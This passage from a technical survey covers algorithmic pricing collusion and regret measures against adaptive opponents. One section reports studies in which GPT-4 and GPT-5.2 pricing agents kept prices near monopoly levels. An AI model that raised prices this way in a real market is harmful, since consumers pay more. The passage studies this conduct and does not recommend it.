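which is 67% for g = 1.8 and 18% for g = 1.2. It disappears if the agents update all their estimates at the same speed, for instance by working out what the action they did not take would have paid. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes the same contrast in a simple pricing model, where memoryless Q-learners price competitively with full feedback and too high with partial feedback.

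Conventional pricing software can make a related mistake. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies programs that estimate a demand curve and then charge the best price for that curve. It finds that prices end up high even though the programs learn no threats. In the market above, a firm that raises its price from 1.50 to 1.60 loses 21% of its sales if its rival stays at 1.50, but only 3% if the rival makes the same move. If a program ignores its rival's price and its data come mostly from periods when both prices moved together, it will estimate that raising its price loses few sales.

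Forcing one program to cut its price can help distinguish coupling from punishment. Once the programs' estimates stop changing, a memoryless rival charges the same price despite the cut, while one that punishes lowers its price in response. The programs with memory in Calvano and colleagues' market did react, and high prices largely vanished without memory, so memoryless coupling does not explain their result. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply to critics that programs learn genuine collusion when they explore at random, but not when they explore mechanically.

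### Is the reaction a punishment?

A rival's reaction to a price cut does not necessarily deter the cut. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, then tested their final strategies with learning switched off. The average price was about 1.78, corresponding to a profit gain close to the original 85%. When one program was forced to cut its price for one period, its rival again responded with a lower price in 99% of pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92%.

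But a forced price rise had the same effect. When one program raised its price to the monopoly level for one period, the other cut its price in 94% of pairs, and then both returned to their earlier prices. The drop and recovery are therefore not specific to undercutting, although the programs could still be punishing any departure from an expected price. In 89% of pairs, all 225 possible starting points led to the same price or cycle of prices. Calvano and colleagues found much the same in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that the programs restart cooperation after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that such a pair must return to its old prices after any disturbance, whether or not its strategies deter anything.

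On average, the best response to a program's partner earned 17.5% more than the program's own strategy, taking all the partner's reactions into account. A one-period price cut fails because the program immediately returns to its old strategy, whereas the best response can keep deviating. By this measure, high prices last because the programs stopped experimenting before they found a profitable way to undercut.

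This seems to contradict the 2020 paper, which reports that both programs were best-responding in about half of the sessions and that the average loss was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier figure covers only changes of one step at a time. But the 2020 paper describes its benchmark as a best response to the rival's final strategy, so this may not fully explain the discrepancy. Differences in training explain at most part of it, because the best response still earned 10.4% more when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule.

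They also paired programs from different sessions. Average prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price. Programs whose original pairs had settled on the same price did no better, at 0.14. That makes it unlikely that prices fell because the programs had learned to defend different prices and were punishing each other's normal price as a violation. When the programs faced a grim trigger player, 77% undercut it within four periods and so lost its cooperation.

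### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no list of the stations that adopted it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they searched each station's price data for abrupt changes in patterns typical of algorithmic pricing. Most of the changes they found came around the time the software spread.

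A station might adopt the software because its local market is already changing, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. The study therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since the headquarters is less likely to be responding to conditions in one small town.

According to the 2020 working paper by Assad and her co-authors, adoption raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. These are percentages of the margin, not the pump price, so if a station had been making 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would add about 2 cents. According to the abstract of a later version, quoted by Harrington (2024), margins in markets with two or three stations rise only if all of them adopt.

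If the software simply found better prices or cut costs, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. The pattern therefore points to an effect on competition but does not show how it arises. Harrington notes that many German stations bought their software from the same developer, a2i Systems. Banchio and Mantegazza cite another of his models, in which a single supplier may design its algorithm to favour high prices so that it can charge more for a licence. Margins alone cannot distinguish this from independent learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that margins rose gradually, which suggests that the algorithms had to learn.

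The main weakness is that the researchers inferred adoption from prices because, as Assad, Clark and colleagues explain in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022), firms' pricing technology is rarely public. Random errors in labelling stations would tend to hide an effect rather than create one. A more serious problem would arise if some breaks in the price data reflected another change that also raised margins, such as a brand's new sales policy. Using headquarters decisions would not remove this problem, because headquarters would also set that policy. But to account for the results, the policy would have to raise margins only where every local rival had made a similar change, and that pattern is harder to explain.

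### Language models as price-setters

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for each firm in nearly the same simulated market. In every period, each agent received up to 100 periods of prices along with its own sales and profits, plus the notes it had written in the previous period, and set a new price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation. The agents could communicate only through prices.

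Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions. One told the agent not to take actions that undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level within 300 periods. With the second version, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods. The first version led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopoly. When the researchers repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, in February 2026, the average price was 1.79.

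To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers looked at the agents' notes. Only 239 of some 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's plans with one of these sentences and erased its other notes. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while using sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The content of the notes therefore affects prices, but only by about 5% of the monopoly markup.

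The evidence that the agents punish each other is weaker. In runs with the first version, when one agent's price was 0.10 lower, the other's next price was about 0.01 lower on average. If the estimated relationship held for a permanent cut of 0.10, the rival's price would eventually fall by about 0.02. An agent that made this cut from a shared price of 1.80 would earn about 6% more profit. A response this mild would not deter price cuts, though the average could hide harsher responses to large or sudden ones. When Fish and colleagues matched agents with different instructions, the agent with the second version charged less and earned more.

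### Training time, settings and unlike rivals

Q-learning programs take a very long time to learn to collude. In experiments by Calvano and colleagues, programs with mid-range settings took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years if each period lasts five minutes. The researchers counter that profits start to rise much earlier, and that firms can train their programs in simulation before using them.

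Simulated training helps only if it carries over to a new rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with different trained rivals and let them continue learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Other kinds of program may need less training. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that more advanced algorithms learned collusive strategies that were best responses to each other much faster than Q-learning, though only in some runs. Language models need no training in the market.

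The results also depend on the settings. Calvano and colleagues found that random changes in demand lowered the profit gain only moderately, to between 70% and 80%. When a firm entered and left the market at random, the gain fell below 60% and many price cuts became profitable. The evidence is mixed on what happens when programs can choose among more prices. With 100 prices instead of 15, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who stopped training after two million periods, found average prices only 24% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, equivalent to a profit gain of somewhat under 40%. More prices mean a larger table, which takes longer to fill, so the training limit may explain part of the gap.

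Most of these simulations pair two copies of the same algorithm, which may make coordination easier. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews studies in which collusion gives way to competitive pricing when programs meet new opponents or explore mostly low prices. But identical software is not always necessary. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, high prices can arise without the firms' algorithms being exactly synchronised, and Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices above the competitive level even with different instructions. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research by the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay in which prices rise for all sellers when only some of them adopt faster pricing technology.

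## Judging a choice by how the others would have reacted

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated how much more a pricing program could have earned, they let its rival react to the new prices. External regret leaves out that reaction. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that the benchmark for external regret describes a situation that could never occur, because the agent would have to play a different action in secret while everyone else kept reacting to the original one.

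A learner can therefore lower its external regret either by earning more or by making the alternatives look worse. Suppose the other agent always punishes a certain action by making every action worthless in the next round. If the learner keeps repeating that action, its regret stops growing, because no other action would have earned anything in those rounds either. Its regret and its payoff per round both go to zero.

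### Two formulas

Let b_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}) be what the others do in round t if the agent has played a_1 to a_{t−1} so far. External regret is then

$$R_T = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\big(a,\, b_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\big) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\big(a_t,\, b_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\big).$$

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead:

$$P_T = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\big(a,\, b_t(a,\dots,a)\big) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\big(a_t,\, b_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\big).$$

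The formulas differ only in the history inside the first sum. For policy regret, the others react to an agent that has played a from the start. If the others do not react, b_t is the same for every history, so the two measures are equal. If anyone randomizes, both measures use expected payoffs.

Ten rounds against tit-for-tat show how far apart they can be:

| Agent's play | Payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
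|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate every round | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Alternate, starting with cooperation | 28 | 6 | 2 |
| Defect every round | 14 | 0 | 16 |

Policy regret always ranks ways of playing by their payoff, because its benchmark does not depend on what the agent did. But the benchmark is only a fixed action, so an agent that changes its action can beat it. An agent that cooperates nine times and defects in the last round earns 32, which is 2 more than the benchmark, so its policy regret is −2.

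### A first move that decides everything

No algorithm can guarantee that its policy regret per round goes to zero against every adaptive agent. Arora and colleagues prove this using an agent that reacts only to the algorithm's first move.

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has at least two actions. Whatever algorithm it uses, it plays some action y first with a positive probability p. The other agent makes every action pay 0 in round 1. From round 2 on, every action pays 0 if the agent started with y, and 1 if it started with anything else. The agent therefore earns (1 − p)(T − 1) on average. If it had played some other action throughout, it would have earned T − 1, so its policy regret is at least p(T − 1). With two actions, the agent plays one of them first with probability at least ½. If y is that action, the agent loses on average at least half of what it could have earned.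 Its external regret is zero, because all actions pay the same in any given round.

Learning cannot help because the harm occurs before the agent has seen any payoff. To cause it, the other agent only needs to know which opening move the algorithm favours, but it must remember that move forever.

Another example from the same paper targets EXP3, a version of multiplicative weights for bandit problems, in which an agent sees only the loss from the action it took. The other agent runs a copy of EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 currently gives it. Actions that EXP3 favours therefore bring larger losses, so its probabilities drift towards equality, and with two actions it loses about ½ per round. An agent that stuck to either action would soon lose almost nothing per round, because the copied calculations would shift probability away from the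 action the agent keeps taking.

### Holding each action for a batch of rounds

A guarantee becomes possible if the other agent has bounded memory, meaning that its reaction depends only on the agent's last m actions. Tit-for-tat meets this condition with m = 1, but grim trigger doesn't meet it for any m.

Arora and colleagues address this problem by applying an existing learning algorithm to batches of rounds. The agent divides the game into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. At the start of each batch, it draws one action from the algorithm and plays it for the whole batch. It then gives the algorithm the batch's average payoff as if it were the payoff of a single round.

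In the first m rounds of a batch, the other agent may still be reacting to the previous batch. After that, it reacts as if the agent had always played its current action. Suppose the agent plays batches of 100 rounds against tit-for-tat. A batch of defections after a batch of cooperation brings 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, an average of 1.04. A batch of cooperation after a batch of defections brings 0 in the first round and 3 in each of the others, an average of 2.97. Batches therefore correctly rank cooperation above defection, whereas in the ten alternating rounds above, defection averaged 5 and cooperation 0.6.

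If the algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the batched version is at most

$$\tau\, R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The algorithm now makes only T/τ choices, but each mistake lasts τ rounds, which gives the first term. The next term allows for m distorted rounds in every batch, and the last for rounds left over at the end. Take a million rounds, m = 1 and an algorithm whose regret is the square root of the number of rounds, leaving constants aside:

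| Batch size | Longer mistakes | Distorted rounds | Left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,162 | 100,000 | 10 | 103,172 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 20,100 |
| 1,000 | 31,623 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 33,623 |

With short batches, the agent learns mostly about reactions to its previous action, and with long ones it is slow to correct mistakes. Over a million rounds, batches of about 100 rounds, the cube root of a million, balance these two problems. Regret is then of order 10,000, whereas the same algorithm would have a regret of order 1,000 against agents that did not react. In general, over T rounds, batching turns a regret of order T^(1/2) into one of order T^(2/3), so regret per round still approaches zero as T grows.

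For EXP3 with two actions and m = 1, the main term of the bound over a million rounds is about 43,000, or 4% of the most an agent could earn. The agent does not need to know m as long as its batches are longer than m, but the bound grows in proportion to m + 1. If it knows m, it can leave the first m payoffs of each batch out of the average. Arora and colleagues show that in one class of problems the bound then grows only with the cube root of m. They also let the benchmark change its action a fixed number of times, since each change spoils at most one more batch.

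### Why the rate cannot improve

The 2012 paper left open whether another method could beat T^(2/3). For bandit problems, *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proves that none can, except perhaps by logarithmic factors. The proof uses an agent that loses 1 every time it changes its action. This counts as a bounded memory of one round because each payoff depends only on the current and previous actions.

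In the hard case, the payoffs of all actions rise and fall together at random, but one action always has a slightly higher payoff than the rest. *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs* (2019) describes the process as a random walk on several time scales, in which each value depends on a few earlier ones, some recent and some much older. If the agent stays with one action for a long time and then tries another, it cannot tell whether the payoff changed because of the new action or because of the walk. It has to compare actions in rounds close together, and each comparison incurs a switching cost.

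Suppose the better action yields ε more reward per round. The agent needs roughly 1/ε² comparisons to find it, and loses about 1/ε² in reward making them. If it never finds the better action, it can lose up to εT over T rounds. With a million rounds and ε = 0.01, both amounts are 10,000. A larger ε would reduce the loss from comparing but increase the possible loss from never finding the better action.

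This problem disappears for switching costs if the agent can see the payoff every action would have brought (full feedback). Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, report that regret of order √T is then possible. They also show that other agents with bounded memory can force regret of order T^(2/3) even under full feedback, at least when payoffs may drift over time. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, prove the same for payoffs that stay within fixed bounds. In their construction, the agent's payoff in each round depends on how good its previous action was and includes a switching cost. The agent therefore can't learn what a different previous action would have brought, even when it sees the payoffs of all its current actions.

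These results show how fast regret must grow but give little information about how large it is in a game of realistic length. Feng and Loh prove a minimum regret of T^(2/3)/(500 log₂ T) over T rounds, which is about 1 for a million rounds.

### When the two kinds of regret conflict

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* gives a game in which an agent cannot keep both policy regret and external regret low, even though policy regret takes more into account. The agent plays 0 or 1 in each round, and in the simplest version its payoff depends on its last three actions. If it played 1 in the previous two rounds, it earns 1 for playing 0 and ½ for playing 1. Otherwise it earns nothing.

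Always playing 1 earns ½ a round, the highest average any sequence can reach. But after two 1s, playing 0 would have earned 1, so the agent's external regret grows by ½ every round. The agent could not have collected that extra ½ each time, because it earns nothing for at least two rounds after a 0. The best sequence without external regret repeats 1, 1, 0. It earns the payoff of 1 whenever it is available, averages ⅓ a round, and has a policy regret of ⅙ a round. The published proof contains the stronger claim that an agent without external regret earns almost nothing here. The cycle 1, 1, 0 is a counterexample to that claim, but external regret and policy regret still conflict.

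According to the paper, another agent pursuing its own interests is unlikely to produce such artificial payoffs, and the conflict provably disappears when both agents use stable no-regret algorithms. An algorithm is stable if different observations in the last m rounds would have changed its strategy only slightly. Multiplicative weights and EXP3 are stable if their learning rates are about 1/√T. In a game of a million rounds, ten different observations would shift the probabilities of multiplicative weights by at most about 1%. Two such learners have policy regret of order m√T, which is better than T^(2/3), because neither reacts sharply to the other's actions.

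The price is a narrower definition. In this version of policy regret, the benchmark for round t is an agent that switched to action a only m rounds earlier:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ u\big(a,\, b_t(h_t^{a})\big) - u\big(a_t,\, b_t(h_t)\big) \Big],$$

where h_t lists the agent's actual actions before round t, and h_t^a lists what they would have been with that switch. Two agents using multiplicative weights in the prisoner's dilemma end up defecting almost all the time. If one of them cooperated for ten rounds, the other would hardly respond, so the alternative looks poor and both agents have low policy regret. The measure does not count a response that takes thousands of rounds to build up. Liu and colleagues object that the result covers only agents who are insensitive to recent history, which excludes much of what makes repeated games interesting.

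### Policy equilibrium

When no-regret learners meet, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* defines the corresponding concept for two agents without policy regret. A policy equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs of reaction rules. If memory lasts one round, agent 1's rule f turns agent 2's last action into agent 1's next one, and agent 2's rule g does the same in the other direction. Together the rules produce long-run frequencies σ of the joint actions. If agent 1 always played a instead, agent 2's rules would respond to a, and the frequencies would change to σ_a. The equilibrium condition for agent 1 is

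$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}[u_1] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma_a}[u_1] \quad \text{for every fixed action } a,$$

and agent 2 must satisfy the same condition.

For example, suppose both agents copy each other's last action and have been cooperating, so each earns 3. If one always defected, the other would defect too and the payoff would fall to 1, so the condition holds. Mutual cooperation is not a coarse correlated equilibrium, because defecting against an agent who kept cooperating would earn 5.

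Every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a policy equilibrium, but this example shows that the converse is false. Two agents who defect whatever the other does are also in policy equilibrium, so agents who avoid policy regret can cooperate but need not. The theory covers only two agents with fixed memories, because with three or more agents it is harder to define what counts as a reaction.

### Comparing whole strategies

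A fixed action is a weak benchmark in a repeated game, where the best alternative may itself react to the others. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the agent with other strategies, which may also change over time. Let π be the strategies the agent used in rounds 1 to T, ρ the others' strategies, and U_T(π, ρ) the agent's expected total payoff. Its repeated policy regret is

$$\max_{\hat{\pi} \in C} U_T(\hat{\pi}, \rho) \; - \; U_T(\pi, \rho),$$

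where C is the set of alternatives allowed. The others keep the same strategies ρ in both terms, but because those strategies depend on the history, their actions can differ.

Liu and colleagues illustrate repeated policy regret with the standard prisoner's dilemma, dividing all payoffs by 5. Two agents who play tit-for-tat earn 0.6 each per round but have an external regret of 0.4 per round, while two who minimize external regret end up earning 0.2 each. The repeated policy regret of mutual tit-for-tat is only 0.4 in total, however long the game lasts, because an agent could have earned more only by defecting in the last round, when its partner had no chance to respond. But two agents who always defect have no repeated policy regret, so low repeated policy regret does not imply cooperation.

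An agent cannot keep repeated policy regret low without restrictions on C and on the other agents. Suppose it has to guess which side of a coin another agent will show, and the other agent always shows the side that the first is less likely to guess. The first agent is right at most half the time, but an alternative that could change freely from round to round would have been right every time. The total change in the alternative must therefore grow more slowly than T. This restriction is not enough if the alternative has perfect recall, because a single unchanging strategy that remembers the whole history can count the rounds and contain a different guess for each one. So the alternative must also have an imperfect memory.

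Liu and colleagues add two opening moves, M₁ and M₂, to the other agent's options in a prisoner's dilemma. In round 2, the other agent copies the agent's first action if it opened with M₁ and does the opposite if it opened with M₂. It then repeats its round-2 action for ever. It chooses the opening that makes permanent defection more likely, given the probabilities with which the agent will start. As in the 2012 proof, the agent could have secured permanent cooperation by starting differently. But here the other agent only has to remember one round, because its own last action tells it what to do next. Limiting agents' memory therefore doesn't rule out such permanent consequences if they can record information in their actions.

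Liu and colleagues assume that memory fades. If two histories agree in their last L rounds, the probability of any action may differ between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is below 1. With γ = ½ and L = 9, for instance, events more than nine rounds ago can change a probability by only about 0.1%.

### Three algorithms and a stag hunt

Even under these conditions, repeated policy regret is hard to minimize. An agent's early choices affect which histories the others see later, so its expected payoff depends on products of probabilities from many rounds. A strategy that no small change would improve can still be far from the best one.

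One of the three algorithms in the 2026 paper requires an oracle, a subroutine that can solve such problems. It works under little more than the necessary conditions, but an efficient oracle may not exist. Another algorithm uses a simpler measure, local repeated policy regret, which adds up what the agent could have gained by changing its strategy in one round at a time. These gains are easy to calculate, so the agent can improve its strategy in small steps. A longer memory makes this approach much more demanding. In the prisoner's dilemma, the bound for a memory of three rounds contains a factor of 4⁴, or 256.

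The remaining algorithm treats the last M rounds as a state and chooses how often each combination of state and action should occur in the long run, which removes the multiplied probabilities. The algorithm requires the other agents to change their strategies slowly. If the total change stays the same, halving the regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds.

The guarantees cover a narrower range of partners than the tit-for-tat example suggests. With two agents, the local method requires γ to be at most ⅛, which means the whole history can change the probability of an action by a factor of at most 8/7. A partner could cooperate 53% of the time after one history and 47% after another, which is close to the limit, while tit-for-tat goes from 100% to 0%. The method based on long-run frequencies only requires agents with bounded memory to give every action some minimum probability,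 so it allows for a partner who plays tit-for-tat but makes a mistake in 5% of rounds.

Liu and colleagues tested the local method in a stag hunt. Both agents earn 1 if they hunt the stag together and 0.5 if they both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, it earns 0.1 and the other earns 0.8. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are Nash equilibria, but an agent that ignores the other's reactions should hunt the stag only if the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. They ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 steps each, with random starting strategies and memories of one, two or three rounds. They report that minimizing local regret led the agents to hunt the stag more often. However, both agents used the same method, and in a stag hunt neither has any reason to desert a partner who is sure to cooperate. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about games in which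 interests conflict more sharply.

### Games with hidden states

Actions often change the situation as well as the payoff. A Markov game represents this with a state that changes depending on the agents' joint actions. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends policy regret to such games, apparently for the first time. If the opponent always responds to the learner's current policy in the way that hurts the learner most, minimizing policy regret amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

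Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, adds hidden information. The agents see only signals of the state, as a self-driving car sees how other drivers move but not what they intend. Play consists of episodes of H steps, and the agent chooses a policy, or complete plan, for each episode. The other agent's policy in episode t, g_t, is a fixed function of the agent's last m policies. Let R_∞(π) be its response once the agent has played π for m episodes, and V^π(g) the agent's expected payoff in an episode. Policy regret is then

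$$\max_{\pi^*} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ V^{\pi^*}\!\big(R_\infty(\pi^*)\big) - V^{\pi_t}(g_t) \right].$$

The algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data so far, each describing both the game and the other agent's reactions. It picks the model that predicts the highest payoff and plays the best policy for that model throughout an epoch, which is a series of episodes. If the prediction is too high, the data will eventually contradict the model, and the algorithm will end the epoch early and choose again. If an epoch runs to its maximum length, that maximum doubles for the next one, so a million episodes need only about 20 epochs if none ends early. The agent therefore spends few episodes waiting for the other agent to adjust to a new policy.

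The resulting regret grows with √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and Arora proves that no algorithm can achieve slower growth. This is compatible with the T^(2/3) limit for bandits because payoffs in those problems could change arbitrarily from round to round, whereas the reaction rule here stays the same, so what the agent learns about it remains true. The rule must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the agent's policy changes the response only slightly, and the signals must be informative enough to tell different models apart. Arora extends the result to unlimited memories that fade geometrically. The result still does not cover other agents that keep revising their rules as they learn, because they can respond differently to the same series of policies later in the game.

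## Trying out actions when each trial changes the other agents

To find out how others respond to an action, an agent usually has to take it. In *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, de Farias and Megiddo compare a driver with an airline. A driver who tries a new route learns how long it takes, and one extra car barely affects tomorrow's traffic. An airline that tries a new price may change what its competitors charge from then on. It learns what the new price brings in, but the old price may never again bring in what it did before.

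### Tests that spoil the answer

Suppose an agent has two actions and suffers no loss as long as it only ever takes one of them. Once it has taken both, it suffers a loss of 1 in every later round, whichever action it takes. In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, Poland and Hutter (2005) point out that any sensible learner will soon try both. It would have done better to stay with the action it took first, but it can only discover this by trying the other.

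No first action is wrong in that example. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give a game in which the agent can go wrong with its first move. These are its payoffs:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays 1** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent plays 2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The agent faces one of two grim-trigger partners. The first plays action 1 until the agent plays action 2, then plays action 3 forever. The second plays action 2 until the agent plays action 1, then plays action 3 forever. The agent would earn a payoff of 2 every round by always playing action 1 with the first partner or action 2 with the second.

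Suppose the agent starts with action 1 with probability q. In the long run it can average at most 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, against the first partner, and at most 2 − q against the second. These limits add up to 3, so no strategy can guarantee more than 1.5 against both. The agent can get 1.5 by tossing a fair coin once and keeping to the result. If it picks the wrong action, it learns immediately from the payoff of 0 which partner it has, but by then the partner has switched to 3 for good.

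Loftin and Oliehoek concede that grim trigger may seem unrealistic between agents who want to cooperate. Still, they think it reasonable that an agent would retreat to a safe but poorer strategy if its partner began by doing something unexpected.

A trap can also depend on a whole series of moves. *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, by de Farias and Megiddo, describes a version of matching pennies in which the agent wins 1 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match. The other agent secretly picks a string of heads and tails, then tosses a fair coin for that many rounds. If the agent's choices in those rounds match the string, the other agent plays tails from then on, so the agent can win every round by playing heads. Otherwise the coin-tossing continues and the agent averages 0. If the string is ten long, the agent has one chance in 1,024 of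 matching it, with no clues and no second attempt. De Farias and Megiddo conclude that some mistakes of this kind are unavoidable, so they are not necessarily a fault in the learning method.

### Longer and longer trials

Even when mistakes can be repaired, fixed batches of rounds may be too short if the agent does not know how long the other agent's memory is. The strategic experts algorithm of de Farias and Megiddo therefore makes its trials longer over time.

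The agent starts with a list of candidate strategies, which researchers in this field call experts. For each one it stores N, the number of phases in which it has followed that strategy, and M, the average payoff it earned in them. Both start at 0. In phase i, the agent does the following:

1. With probability 1/i, it picks a strategy from the list at random. Otherwise it picks the one with the highest M.
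2. It adds 1 to that strategy's N and follows the strategy for N rounds.
3. It calculates R, the average payoff in those rounds, and updates the strategy's record:

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{2}{N+1}\,(R-M).$$

It then moves to phase i + 1. The weight 2/(N + 1) is the latest phase's share of all the rounds the agent has spent on that strategy, so M is the strategy's average payoff per round. Unlike external regret, M includes only payoffs that the strategy actually earned.

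Suppose the candidates are to cooperate always and to defect always, the other agent plays tit-for-tat, and the agent happens to defect in its first four phases. If it later tries cooperation, always straight after a phase of defection, each trial starts with a 0. The averages develop like this:

| Phases spent on the strategy | Average from defecting | Average from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
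| 2 | 2.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

After three phases of cooperation, the agent will normally rate cooperation above defection, whose average payoff has by then fallen towards 1. From then on, the agent cooperates except when it explores, and its payoff per round approaches 3.

An agent that has started with defection can take a very long time to return to cooperation, because it does so only by exploring, and it explores less and less. The expected number of cooperative trials reaches three only after about 600 phases, by which time the agent has defected for nearly 190,000 rounds. In their second paper, de Farias and Megiddo show that exploring with probability i^(−α), where α lies between 0 and 1, greatly reduces the time the algorithm needs. With α = ½, the expected number reaches three after about 18 phases, or some 130 rounds.

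The second paper also considers doing all the exploration at the start. According to its bound, this makes the best use of a limited number of phases, but the agent will miss any later change in the other agent's behaviour. Fixed-length phases may be necessary in practice, but they weaken the guarantee. For example, ten rounds of cooperation with tit-for-tat average 2.7 a round if they follow a defection, so with ten-round phases the agent can count on about 2.7 a round instead of 3.

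### Flexible partners

The algorithm has one guarantee that requires no assumptions about the other agent. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much per round as any candidate strategy earned in the rounds when the agent followed it. This guarantee is modest because it holds even if the agent sets off a grim trigger in its first round, after which no strategy on its list earns much.

For the agent to do as well as if it had followed the best candidate from the start, the other agent must be flexible. This means that for each candidate there are constants μ, c and r, with r greater than ¼, such that after any history h the average payoff ū_s from following the candidate for the next s rounds satisfies

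$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\bar{u}_s-\mu|\;\big|\;h\,\big] \le \frac{c}{s^{r}}.$$

This means a trial of a given length is equally reliable however the agent has behaved so far. Tit-for-tat is flexible towards the two candidates above. Cooperating for s rounds averages either 3 or 3 − 3/s, and defecting averages either 1 or 1 + 4/s, so the condition holds with c = 4 and r = 1. Grim trigger is not flexible, because steady cooperation averages 3 before the agent's first defection and 0 after it.

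Loftin and Oliehoek prove that fictitious play also fails the test, although an agent using it never tries to punish anyone. In their three-column game, a partner using fictitious play chooses action 1 as long as it has seen the agent play 1 more often than 2. If the agent switches to action 2 after playing action 1 for 100 rounds, it earns 0 for the next 100 rounds, an average of 1 in the round after that, when the partner is indifferent, and 2 in every later round. If it switches after 10,000 rounds, it earns 0 for the next 10,000.

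After a trial of 50 rounds in the first case, or 5,000 in the second, the agent would estimate the value of action 2 at 0, although its long-run value is 2. To get within 0.1 of the correct value, the agent must keep playing action 2 for about 20 times as long as it played action 1. Because the required length depends on how long the agent played action 1, no fixed c and r can allow for it.

The error does no harm in this game, because both actions are worth 2 in the long run. It matters more in a game where both agents earn 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. A partner using fictitious play will switch to A once more than a third of the agent's past choices are A. But if an agent using the strategic experts algorithm settles on B early, it will try A only in rare, short trials. The share of A in its history shrinks, and the agent may earn 1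 per round forever when it could have earned 2.

### A partner that the agent cannot judge in time

Loftin and Oliehoek therefore weaken the assumption. They call a partner open-ended if each candidate strategy e has a value μ_e that does not depend on the history:

$$V(e \mid h) = \mu_e \quad \text{for every history } h,$$

where V(e | h) is the long-run average payoff from following e for ever after h. The agent can make no permanent mistakes with such a partner, but there is no limit on how long recovery may take. If both agents have the same payoffs and the candidates are fixed actions, a partner using fictitious play is open-ended.

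An agent facing an open-ended partner could switch to the best action at any time and eventually earn its full value. The difficulty is finding out which action is best. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that no algorithm can be sure of doing so, using a game with N actions in which both agents earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. For any algorithm and any small positive δ, they construct an open-ended partner against which the agent's long-run average falls short of the best fixed action's by at least

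$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right]^2.$$

As δ goes to zero, this approaches 0.06 for three actions, 0.32 for ten and ½ for a very large number. A simplification in the last line of the proof makes the formula slightly too favorable to the algorithm. The line before it gives 0.08 for three actions and 0.36 for ten.

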